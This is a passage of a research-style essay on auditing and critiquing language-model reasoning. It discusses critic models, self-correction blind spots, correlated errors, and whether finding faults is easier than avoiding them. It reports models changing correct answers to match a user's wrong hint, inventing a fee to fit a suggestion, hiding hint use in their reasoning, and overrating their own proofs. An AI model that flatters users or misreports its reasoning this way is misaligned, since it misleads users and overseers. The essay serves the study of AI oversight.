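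Both judges were among the nine models they scored. The results show no obvious favouritism, because Claude did badly by its own scoring, and GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences as a whole about as often as Claude did. Lenient scoring of its own defences does not explain why GPT-5.4 came first, since the two judges disagreed about only 0.5 per cent of them. Both judges could still favour a certain style of argument, so judges from other model families would be a better check.

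All eight models with readable reasoning defended that reasoning better than the justification they gave afterwards, even though the justification is the version meant for an audience. The gap is small, mostly between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the procedure may have caused some of it. Models could see both texts when defending their reasoning, but only the justification when defending the justification. The reasoning was also usually longer, but length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's reasoning was available only as a summary shorter than its justification, and Claude still defended the summary better.

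Each of these models used one scheme in its reasoning and another in its justification on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. The most common alternative to value-based practical reasoning was the argument from consequences, which rose from about 8 per cent of the reasoning to 16 per cent of the justifications. For example, a model might reason that breaking a promise would be disloyal, and then tell the user that breaking it would upset a friend. Claude classified all the schemes, so some of the switches may come from inconsistent classification, but random inconsistency would not explain why they tended towards consequences. Anyone who read only the justifications would probably overestimate how much the models had relied on consequences.

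### An auditor that does not know the answer

Edward Chang's *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method* (2023) takes a more general approach. In his Critical Reading Inquisitive Template, or CRIT, a language model scores a research paper, opinion piece or news article and gives reasons for the score. CRIT uses methods such as asking for definitions, refuting claims through questions and imagining how things might have been different. If one of the document's reasons is itself a claim, CRIT looks for a document that supports it and evaluates that document too. This resembles Bea's habit of asking "Why?" about every reason, except that CRIT looks for the answers in documents.

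Chang and Geng adapted CRIT for RAudit, whose auditor scores a reasoning trace from 0 to 1 on each of four points:

- whether the conclusion follows from the steps
- whether evidence supports the claims
- whether the model considered alternatives
- whether the evidence is of the right kind for a claim about causes

If the combined score is below 0.8, the auditor criticises the trace and the model tries again, up to five times.

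Walton's critical questions vary with the form of the argument, whereas RAudit's auditor checks the same four points every time. It therefore can't pick the wrong scheme, but it also isn't prompted to ask, for instance, whether an expert is speaking outside her field. If the four scores have equal weight, a trace that scores 1 on three points and 0.2 on logical validity still averages 0.8, even though a single invalid step should be enough to fail a proof. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a standard record of a model's claims, evidence and objections, with pass-or-fail conditions as well as scores. They state that no objective measure of reasoning quality exists, and that their scores measure only how well a record complies with a stated policy.

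Chang and Geng call the auditor's ignorance of the answer *blindness*. Because the auditor doesn't need to know the answer, people can use the method on questions that nobody has answered yet. The auditor also can't give the answer away, so if the model corrects itself, it has worked out the correction on its own.

Chang and Geng tested this on 500 school mathematics problems, to which they added a confident but wrong hint. In one example, Llama 3.3 added 20 and 25 to get 45, but then answered 50 "to align with your suggestion". The auditor can object without knowing the right answer, because the trace contradicts itself. The hints lowered the accuracy of six models by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points, and a firmly worded audit then raised it by 2.6 to 6.4. Llama's accuracy fell from 96.2 to 90.2 per cent with the hints and rose to 96.6 after the audit.

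The audit may have contributed less than these gains suggest. Chang and Geng compared the audited answers with a single unaudited attempt, so a second attempt without criticism might have produced part of the improvement. In the example, the auditor also told the model not to prioritize outside hints. Every hint in this test was wrong, so that advice could only help. A user's hint is sometimes right, and the same advice would then do harm.

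Blindness also means the auditor can miss errors that are consistent throughout the trace. If a model misreads a problem but makes no further mistakes, every step supports the next. Chang and Geng's second test, on claims about causes, leaves room for many such errors. Suppose a company finds that employees who took a training course sell more than those who didn't. A model may conclude that the course works and support this with accurate figures, without considering that the keenest employees were the ones who signed up. An auditor has to know to ask about this, because the figures do not contradict the conclusion.

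In 51 of the causal cases, no audit corrected any of the five models. Chang and Geng take these cases to show the limit of checking the reasoning process, because the reasoning looked rigorous and the answer was still wrong, but that description doesn't fit all of them. In eight cases there was little or no reasoning to audit, and in a few the model had reached the right verdict but failed to name the factor that distorted the evidence. The auditor also made mistakes, and was right only a third of the time when it diagnosed a biased selection of cases.

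### How the wording of a critique matters

Chang and Geng also varied the auditor's tone. In the mathematics test, the polite auditor helped less than the firm one, and it slightly lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They concluded that models need an authoritative critic to get them to abandon a user's wrong suggestion. But the polite auditor often repeated the suggestion. In one case, Claude correctly calculated that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The polite auditor praised the calculation, then asked whether the suggestion of $11,403 meant that Claude had missed a setup fee, and Claude invented one. Because the polite auditor also gave bad advice, the test doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

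The causal test is a better comparison, because Chang and Geng kept the criticism the same and changed only its introduction, which was either friendly or stern. The stern introduction led models to correct more of their wrong answers (30.7 per cent, up from 25.2) but also to abandon more of their right ones (28.8 per cent, up from 19.3). Out of 1,130 answers, criticism produced a net gain of 54 right answers with the friendly introduction and 39 with the stern one.

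The effect varied between models. GPT-3.5 abandoned many more right answers under stern criticism without correcting any more wrong ones, while GPT-4o responded in much the same way whether or not the criticism was stern. All the models in the test are now old, and the results depend on which model grades the answers. Criticism did more good than harm for four of the five models when GPT-4o graded the causal answers, but more harm than good for four of the five when GPT-5.2 graded the same answers. The safest conclusion is that a model may change its answer because of a critic's manner, so a change of answer is weak evidence that the criticism was sound.

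### Defensible, true, or the real reason

Suppose a patient asks a model whether she can safely take two drugs together, and mentions that she hopes so. The model says yes and cites a leading pharmacologist. An auditor might want to know whether this argument is defensible, whether the drugs are safe together, or whether the pharmacologist's opinion led the model to say yes. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

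Critical questions test whether an argument is defensible. If the pharmacologist is a real, unbiased expert in the right field, has evidence, and has colleagues who agree, the argument is good. Its conclusion may still be false, perhaps because an unpublished trial has just found a dangerous interaction. To find out whether the conclusion is true, the auditor needs evidence about the drugs themselves. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion, as in Yue and Qu's geometry test, where right answers came with unsupported derivations. The moral dilemmas had no agreed truth to check, so a high score on them means only that the model defended its verdict well.

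The model's real reason is harder to establish. It might have said yes to please the patient and only afterwards found the pharmacologist to cite as support, and more questions about the pharmacologist would not reveal this. Henselmans and colleagues think their results count against the idea that models only imitate moral reasoning, since an imitation should fail under specific questions. This is too optimistic, because a fluent model, like a good lawyer, may be able to defend a position it reached for other reasons. The differences between schemes do suggest that a model's justification often doesn't faithfully summarize its reasoning, but that reasoning may not be the real basis of the verdict either.

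A more direct test is to change the suspected reason and see whether the answer changes. The auditor could ask about the same drugs without mentioning what the patient hopes. Chang and Geng's mathematics test made this kind of comparison by giving models the same problems with and without the wrong hint. Accuracy dropped with the hints, which shows that they influenced some answers, regardless of what the traces contained. Researchers have also shortened or corrupted a model's written reasoning and found that the answer sometimes stayed the same, so the model can't have depended on the part they changed. According to Chang and Chang, reasoning models that use a hint mention it in their visible reasoning less than half the time.

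Which question matters most depends on what the audit is for. The patient needs to know whether the drugs are safe together. A hospital that must account for the advice needs an argument it can defend. Anyone deciding whether to let the model advise other patients needs to know the real reason for its answer, because a model that says yes to please one hopeful patient is likely to do the same for the next, regardless of which drugs they ask about.

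## Why the critic should not be the author

The first of the four premises behind a separate critic is that whoever produced an argument is poorly placed to find its faults. If this is right, asking a model that advises patients to reread its own answer for mistakes would work badly, even though the theory of roles allows it and it would be the cheapest way to audit the model. Psychologists tested this premise on people long before anyone could test it on language models.

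### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people evolved the ability to reason mainly so that they could argue with each other. By reasoning they mean finding and judging reasons, which is only a small part of thinking. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier gives the example of a couple choosing a flat. Martin wants the one in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah, who prefers one in Soho, answers that her own commute would be longer. Martin replies that she goes to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday.

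Martin's opening argument was one-sided and rather weak, and the theory predicts both. It was one-sided because he wanted to convince Sarah, and reasons for choosing Soho would not have helped. Psychologists call this tendency *myside bias*, or confirmation bias. It was weak because Sarah could have raised any of a dozen objections, and answering the one she chose took less effort than preparing for them all. Mercier calls this laziness. Sarah, by contrast, loses out if she accepts a bad argument or rejects a good one, so she should judge Martin's reasons strictly but fairly.

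People who reason alone have nobody to challenge them, and they do badly when their first impression is strong and wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10, find an argument for that answer and stop.

Scientific training doesn't seem to cure the bias. Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists’ Argumentative Reasoning*, describe a 1977 experiment that gave physical scientists, psychologists and ministers of religion a puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three. Fewer than 40 per cent of the scientists found the rule, and they often stuck to hypotheses that the evidence had refuted. The ministers seemed better at questioning their own ideas. But the puzzle lay outside the scientists' fields, so they may do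 better in their own work.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tricked people into criticising their own arguments. They asked 237 Americans, recruited online, to solve five short logic problems by choosing from five answers and explaining each choice. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument supposedly from somebody else. They could keep their answer or change it. On one problem, the reminder showed an answer they had not given, and their real answer and argument were presented as the other person's.

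Afterwards, 53 per cent of the participants said they had noticed the switch. Of the others, 56 per cent (60 out of 108) rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. The rejection rate was 66 per cent for arguments supporting wrong answers but only 41 per cent for those supporting right ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, gave similar figures: 58 per cent overall, 69 per cent for wrong answers and 43 per cent for right ones. This time the participants first gave a quick intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Only 23 of 164 changed it on the problem that mattered, and they were about as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Writing the argument did not help people find their mistakes, but many found them when they read it as someone else's.

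Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that people who missed the switch were not paying much attention. They did tend to have got the problem wrong. Inattention could explain their original mistakes, but it is harder to see why it would make them reject their bad arguments more often than their good ones.

In the first experiment, the share of right answers on the switched problem rose from 41 to 62 per cent, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that people judged the arguments well. Participants who had been wrong were told that they had chosen the right answer, so they only had to keep it to be right. If everyone had kept the answer attributed to them, 59 per cent would have been right. The difference between 66 and 41 per cent is much better evidence.

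The trick also changed two things at once, since participants believed both that the argument was a stranger's and that it contradicted their own answer. People are lenient even towards other people's arguments when they agree with the conclusion, so disagreement may do more than separate authorship to make a good critic. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that fits this view, in which it made no apparent difference whether equally strong arguments came from a trusted or a distrusted source. If the same is true of models, a separate critic that agrees with the proponent's answer may be almost as lenient as the proponent.

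Strictness also causes false alarms. The participants who had been right rejected about two-fifths of their own good arguments.

### What discussion adds

Discussion gives people both a separate critic and a disagreement. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested its effect on Swiss students in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, using a puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say we can't know, because we aren't told whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes, because if she is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

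Only 22 per cent of the students got this right alone, but 63 per cent did after talking it over in groups of three to five. In 11 groups, at least one member had already found the answer, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of these, a single student persuaded companions who all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three more groups worked it out although none of their members had done so alone. (The researchers left out one group that rejected the right answer for a defensible reason, that a widower may be neither married nor unmarried.)

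The students who were right were not always the most confident, which suggests that their arguments persuaded the others. In another experiment, 42 students in Paris read a single printed argument against their answer to puzzles such as the bat-and-ball problem. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 18 of 40 cases, and from the right answer to a wrong one in 0 of 35.

This is an excellent result for the critics, but the researchers deliberately chose puzzles whose solutions are easy to recognise. In an earlier study they cite, confidence did mislead pairs solving easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, the pair adopted the wrong answer in 7 of 12 cases.

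### An objection to the evolutionary explanation

In *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci does not dispute that people are biased, but he doubts that Mercier and Sperber have explained why. He asks what speakers gain by persuading others to share their beliefs. Myside bias only helps us spread what we already believe, whether or not that is true or convenient. This is different from making other people believe whatever suits us, which might well be useful. If Sarah knows that she has better evidence than Martin, she can simply show it to him, and if they have the same evidence, she is as likely as he is to be the one who is mistaken.

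Mercier and Sperber could answer that biased arguers divide the work efficiently. They imagine two engineers choosing between a suspension bridge and a cantilever bridge. If each argues for one design and then judges the other's case, each has to find only half the arguments. Dogramaci replies that the reasons for and against most everyday choices are not so hard to find, and that it is unclear why a mind should work better when it looks for reasons on only one side. He allows that long mathematical proofs may be an exception, because someone who spends years trying to prove a conjecture may find useful intermediate results that a less committed person would miss.

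This is a good objection to the evolutionary story, but it doesn't undermine the experiments. The case for a separate critic depends only on the finding that people miss faults in their own arguments, whatever the reason. The objection matters more for anyone who wants to apply the theory to machines. Language models did not evolve by arguing with one another, so if they also overlook their own mistakes, there must be a different explanation.

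### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

If people judge arguments best when they disagree, a group that agrees could appoint someone to disagree. The Catholic Church used to appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against candidates for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared appointed critics with real ones in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), and found that a real dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than a devil's advocate, even when the others knew that the advocate believed what he was saying. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further support for the view they already held.

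Most critic models are devil's advocates, because a prompt tells them to look for faults whether or not they have reason to expect any. Nemeth's results do not show that this makes them ineffective, since a person may dismiss an objection because the objector is only playing a part, but a model revising an answer may not. Still, a critic that disagrees only because it was told to has no particular fault in mind. A model that has solved the problem itself and reached a different answer is more like a real dissenter, because it can compare the two solutions and look for the point where they diverge.

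### Whether models overlook their own mistakes

Early attempts to have models correct themselves were discouraging. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Tyen and colleagues found in the same year that models had trouble finding errors but could correct them once somebody pointed them out. These results left it unclear whether the models lacked the knowledge to recognise a mistake or had it and did not use it.

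Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations with a design much like the switched arguments. He placed an error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and kept everything else the same. A model that corrects the user's error but not the same error in its own answer must have had the knowledge needed to correct it.

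Tsui calls this gap the *self-correction blind spot* and measures it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80 times out of 100 when the error is the user's, but only 28 times when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models, none of them trained to reason at length. It was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable commercial model.

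When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3 per cent. He traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show finished answers and seldom show anyone noticing a mistake halfway through. In several widely used collections, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training one model on just 5,306 examples of error correction reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. So developers can largely train this habit away, unlike a bias that serves some purpose.

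However, Tsui had planted these errors, so the models were not judging their own work. He says that his results concern the conversational role of the text, not its authorship. He also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he moved these to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. This figure matters more for choosing a critic, because it suggests that a model misses most of its real mistakes even when they seem to be someone else's.

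Reasoning models also recover from planted errors more often than from their own. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, researchers inserted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning traces of three DeepSeek-R1 models. In 55 to 78 per cent of school mathematics problems, the models gave the right final answer without correcting the error in the trace. When their reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion without any interference, the final answer was right at most about 11 per cent of the time. A planted slip is usually a mistake the model would not have made itself, which may make it easier to correct.

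More recent models can still overrate their own work. DeepSeek reported that the proof-writing model in its DeepSeekMath-V2 system tended to mark its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found errors in them.

### Criticising one's own answer or another model's

Tang and colleagues had six models solve problems from eight tests in mathematics and science. Each model then criticised and revised its own solutions. It also criticised and revised solutions by other models, half of them right and half wrong. The table gives the average percentage of right answers:

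| Model | Answering directly | After criticising its own solutions | After criticising others' solutions (50% right at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Five of the six models made their own answers worse by criticising them. The exception was o1-mini, an early reasoning model, but its gain came from two tests on which its first attempts had been unusually poor. On the other six tests, self-criticism lowered its average by about three points.

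Every model improved on the other models' solutions, by 5 to 16 points. These gains are not a fair test of whether models criticise others better than themselves, because a model's own wrong answers are all to problems it has just failed to solve, while another model's wrong answers include some to problems the critic can solve easily. The critic would therefore correct more of the other model's answers even if it had no bias in favour of its own work.

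The first and last columns show that four of the six models would have scored higher by ignoring the other model's solution and answering the question themselves. Only Mistral Large and o1-mini did better as critics. All six models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the same comparison would be worth making for any new critic. A fair test of the effect of authorship would also need to have the author and an equally able model critique the same solutions.

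*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied self-criticism with a much newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed biological explanations for four unexpected experimental findings, and the same model, acting as critic, raised objections. The proposer conceded 61 per cent of the critic's 332 demands. Byun and colleagues then reran the process from the same initial hypotheses with zero, one or five rounds of criticism, and had another model judge whether the final explanations described the same mechanism.

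Byun and colleagues found that explanations produced with and without one round of criticism differed 34.5 percentage points more often than explanations from repeated runs of the same procedure. Going from one round to five added only 1.3 points. The correct explanations are unknown, so the researchers could not tell whether the changes were improvements.

The repeated runs give some reason for doubt. The process reached the same mechanisms every time without criticism, but after one round of criticism, 58 to 76 per cent of the mechanisms differed from one run to the next. A critic that was finding definite faults would probably have changed the runs in more similar ways, although one fault can have several good repairs.

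### A fresh context, a different role or a different model

When the critic is a model, developers can separate it from the author in several ways. They can open a new session so that the critic doesn't see the conversation that produced the answer, present the answer as somebody else's work, or use another model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) treats a fresh context as one form of independence and a later round of review as another possible form.

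Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the fresh context using 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. The same model reviewed them under four conditions. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure and reaches 100 per cent only if both are perfect:

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| In a fresh session | 28.6% |
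| In the session that produced the work | 27.1% |
| By a second copy of the model that was given the context | 23.8% |
| A second time in the session that produced the work | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the old one. But it was not significantly better than a single review in the old session, and the 1.5-point difference would matter little in practice. Song originally reported a larger advantage, which turned out to come from the first of three runs.

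Reviewing the work again doesn't provide independence either. In another of Song's experiments, a second round of review produced 62 per cent more false alarms and made the overall result worse. Song attributes this to the model reinforcing its earlier misjudgements instead of gaining a new perspective. A reviewer that has already reported the obvious errors may also start objecting to things that are correct.

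A new session usually also changes the role, since the work now arrives in a user's message. Tsui's experiment isolates this change, and his results suggest that it helps mainly with errors the model can already recognise. Changing the role takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to do it. But a critic with a fresh context may not see the original request, and then it can't tell whether the answer does what the user wanted.

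Neither change gives the critic new information. If a model has wrongly learned that a function sorts a list in descending order, it will repeat the error in every session and role. Only another model or outside evidence is likely to correct it.

Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, tested the argumentative theory by having four models of different sizes and makers answer 100 questions about common misconceptions. Scores hardly changed when each model revised its own answers alone over four rounds. When the models criticised each other's answers before revising, their scores rose overall and became more alike. Irrelevant criticism did not produce this improvement, so the content of the objections mattered.

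Pecher also looked for the human pattern of producing arguments lazily and judging them strictly, using a random sample of ten questions. After the initial answers, the models were right 14 more times out of 160 in the debate than when revising alone, which is slight evidence for the theory. The three smaller models did better in the debate, but the largest did worse. The smaller models may have improved because the other models' answers contained facts they lacked, and not because of stricter judgement. Pecher also saw majorities persuade a model to give up a right answer, as sometimes happens in human groups.

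### Blind spots that models share

Using a different model as the critic helps only if its mistakes differ from the author's. Many developers train their models on much the same web pages, books and programs, and some train new models on the output of existing ones. Two models from different companies may therefore have learned the same misconception.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlap. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they had different makers and architectures.

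Suppose a proponent and a critic each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and the critic endorses any answer that matches its own. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4 questions, and the critic will endorse the proponent's wrong answer on only one or two of these. If they are instead both wrong on 12 questions and choose the same wrong option on 60 per cent of them, the critic will endorse about 7 wrong answers, even though it is just as accurate as before.

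In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. A critic that resembles the author can therefore share the author's leniency towards its work, even if the critic has never seen that work before.

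Both studies compare answers, so they probably overstate the difficulty for a critic that reads a reasoning trace, which may notice an invalid step in a problem it would have got wrong itself. Even so, using a critic from a different company is a poor guarantee of independence. Developers can test for independence by giving both models questions with known answers and counting how many of the proponent's errors the critic repeats. But they can't just choose the critic with the least overlap, because a weak model may avoid the proponent's mistakes only by making many others.

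## Is it easier to find a fault than to avoid one?

Even a critic with different blind spots from the proponent's has to be good enough to find the proponent's mistakes. The second premise is that finding mistakes is easier than avoiding them. The proponent has to get every step of a solution right, while the critic can refute it by finding one wrong step. If a solution has 20 steps and the proponent has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, the whole solution will be right only 36 per cent of the time. The *generator-verifier gap* is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them.

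The logic is clearest for general claims. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as a statement that some proposition holds for every input that meets certain conditions. A counterexample is an input that meets the conditions but makes the proposition false. Suppose a proponent writes a program to find the largest number in a list. The program starts with 0 as the largest number so far, and replaces that value whenever it finds a larger one. Given 3, 8 and 5, it correctly returns 8. Given −4 and −2, it returns 0, which isn't on the list. The critic only has to produce that second list, and anybody can run the program on it to see it fail. The list is a *witness*, a piece of evidence that lets others check an objection directly.

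A witness can also expose a gap in a proof. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by Claude Sonnet 4 at an olympiad problem. The proof had to cover every number that is not an even integer, but it covered only numbers made up of an odd integer plus a fraction of at least two-thirds. The number 2.1 is a witness to the gap because the proof missed it. It shows that this proof fails to establish the conclusion, not that the conclusion is false.

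### Where the advantage disappears

The proponent can repair the program by starting with the first number on the list instead of 0. To certify the new version, the critic has to be sure that no list will break it. A million successful tests would not be enough, so the critic needs a general argument, much like the one the proponent would need.

The arithmetic that helps a critic reject wrong solutions also leads it to reject correct ones. A critic with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to each sound step will raise at least one false alarm in about 64 per cent of correct 20-step solutions. A critic that is no more reliable per step than the proponent therefore can't approve long correct solutions any more reliably than the proponent can write them.

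The critic also loses its advantage if it sees only the answer. If the proponent says only that there are 292 ways to change a dollar into cents, nickels, dimes, quarters and half-dollars, the critic has to count them too to check this.

Checking can even be harder than producing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many right answers, whoever answers it needs to find only one, while a checker has to judge whatever answer it receives. For example, it is easy to draw two networks that are not rearrangements of each other by giving one an extra link, but it can be much harder to tell whether two tangled networks that somebody else drew are the same. Similarly, programmers can choose a simple method for their own program, but to check a colleague's they have to understand whatever method the colleague chose.

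### Producing, judging and criticising

OpenAI researchers measured these abilities in language models several years ago. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to answer questions, to judge whether an answer had flaws, and to write critiques that named a flaw. Most of the questions asked for a summary of one aspect of a text. To compare the three abilities on one scale, they had a model write two answers and then chose between them in different ways:

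- at random, which measures how well the model produces answers
- by the model's own judgement of which answer was less likely to have flaws
- by how severe a flaw the model's critiques exposed, after a person (or a program, for artificial tasks) had thrown out the invalid critiques

Choosing answers by judgement or by critique gave better results than choosing at random, except on tasks the models could not do at all. On the other tasks, then, models found faults more easily than they avoided them. Whether judgement or critique worked better depended on the task. On summaries, and on a logic task that asked for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, models were better at recognising that an answer was flawed than at naming the flaw. On addition and reading comprehension, critiques worked better. The method slightly favours critiques, because a model can try out doubtful objections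 and rely on somebody else to discard the bad ones.

The shortfall in criticising summaries did not shrink as models grew. Saunders and colleagues take this to mean that even large models may have relevant knowledge they don't express as critiques. Such a model can correctly reject a summary but can't explain why, so neither the proponent nor a judge learns what is wrong.

They also found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found flaws in more than 85 per cent of the worst models' summaries but in fewer than 70 per cent of the best models'. Even where people had found a flaw, critic models were less successful at criticising the summaries from larger models. Larger models still criticised their own summaries more successfully than smaller models criticised theirs, because skill at criticism increased faster with size than the difficulty of the task did.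 Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this would always be so.

The figures depend on people noticing flaws, which they often failed to do. Unaided, they found flaws in 54 per cent of one set of model-written summaries, but when they could read a model's critiques, they found flaws in 78 per cent. Larger models may therefore seem better partly because their flaws are harder to notice. The paper also concedes that for some questions, finding a fault is no easier than avoiding one. Judging a plan for solving climate change, for example, may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the climate.

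### Critiques that come with a witness

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, build a whole test of AI models on witnesses. They want it to work even when people can no longer write reliable answer keys for the hardest questions. They define a witness as something that certifies an error and that a judge can verify from a short excerpt of the answer, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines. A critique is a claim together with a witness that is sufficient for a judge to evaluate it. The claim can be of three types:

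- *Incorrectness*: the answer contains a specific error.
- *Ill-posedness*: the question itself is ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. The witness might be two readings of the question that lead to different answers.
- *Obscurity*: the answer leaves out so much that nobody can check it with reasonable effort. The witness might be an undefined symbol or an important claim with no justification.

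The third type keeps the burden of proof on the proponent, because the critic doesn't have to show that the missing step is false. Ill-posedness differs from the other two types because the fault lies with whoever asked the question. The test drops the question without penalising the answer.

An answer counts as correct if no critic produces a witness that passes checking within a fixed budget. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is one-sided. A verified witness shows that the answer is wrong, but the absence of one shows only that the answer survived these critics. Aristotle's questioner was in the same position when he failed to reach a contradiction.

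Eight models wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answered each other's questions and criticised the answers. To find out whether criticising was easier than answering, Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, in place of an answer key:

| Model | Answers that GPT-5.4 judged correct | Critiques that GPT-5.4 agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 98.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 94.4% |
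| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.7% | 94.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 88.3% |
| Phi-4 | 31.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 95.3% |

They conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, got fewer than one answer in six right but appears to have been an excellent critic. But the four strongest models were slightly worse at criticising answers than at writing them.

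### What the agreement rates measure

The agreement rates are much weaker evidence than they look, because nearly all the critiques behind them seem to have given the same verdict. This shows in the paper's F1 scores, which leave out cases where the critic and the answer key agree on the negative verdict. If there are no such cases, a critic with an agreement rate of *A* must have an F1 score of 2*A*/(1 + *A*). For GPT-3.5 this is 2 × 0.953/1.953, or 0.976, which is exactly the score in the paper. The other seven scores fit the formula to within about 0.001. If nearly all the verdicts were the same, a program that always gave the common verdict would have agreed with GPT-5.4 about as often as the models did.

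The most likely explanation is that the rates cover only objections. In the main experiment, critics called 1,201 answers right and 618 wrong, and a score that counted both verdicts would reflect that mixture. If so, the rates measure precision but not recall. GPT-3.5's objections were nearly always sound, but it may have missed most of the faults. High precision would also have been fairly easy to achieve, because half of the models were weak and made many obvious mistakes.

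Another analysis in the paper does give some idea of how many errors the critics missed. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of surviving answers to the same question were compatible. If they were not, at least one was wrong and the critics had missed it. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2 per cent, incompatible. For pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, the rate was between 14.5 and 18.3 per cent, so the critics had missed errors even by the weakest model. For pairs among the four strongest models, it was at most 0.4 per cent. That low rate is encouraging, but comparing answers would not reveal an error that both models made, or two bad proofs of the same true conclusion.

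GPT-5.4, which serves as the answer key, can also make mistakes. If it misses a subtle flaw, the author's answer counts as correct, and a critic that found the flaw is scored as raising a false alarm. Both errors would be most common with the strongest models, whose flaws are the hardest to see. GPT-5.4 may also miss the same kinds of flaws as GPT-5.2, which comes from the same company.

The main experiment better supports the narrower claim that checking an alleged fault in a mathematical answer is easier than finding one. Panels of models unanimously upheld 566 of about 620 alleged faults, rejected 10 and sent the other 44 to people. So once a critic has pointed to a specific fault, others can usually settle whether it is real.

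### Tests against faults marked by experts

Human experts provide a better answer key, but producing it takes many hours. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They marked 1,080 as correct and 780 as wrong, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong.

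Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly, and Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But this comparison sets a very low bar. A model that approved every step would be right about the correct steps and wrong about the others, so its score as a critic would equal its score as an author. To do better, it would only have to catch one error without raising a false alarm.

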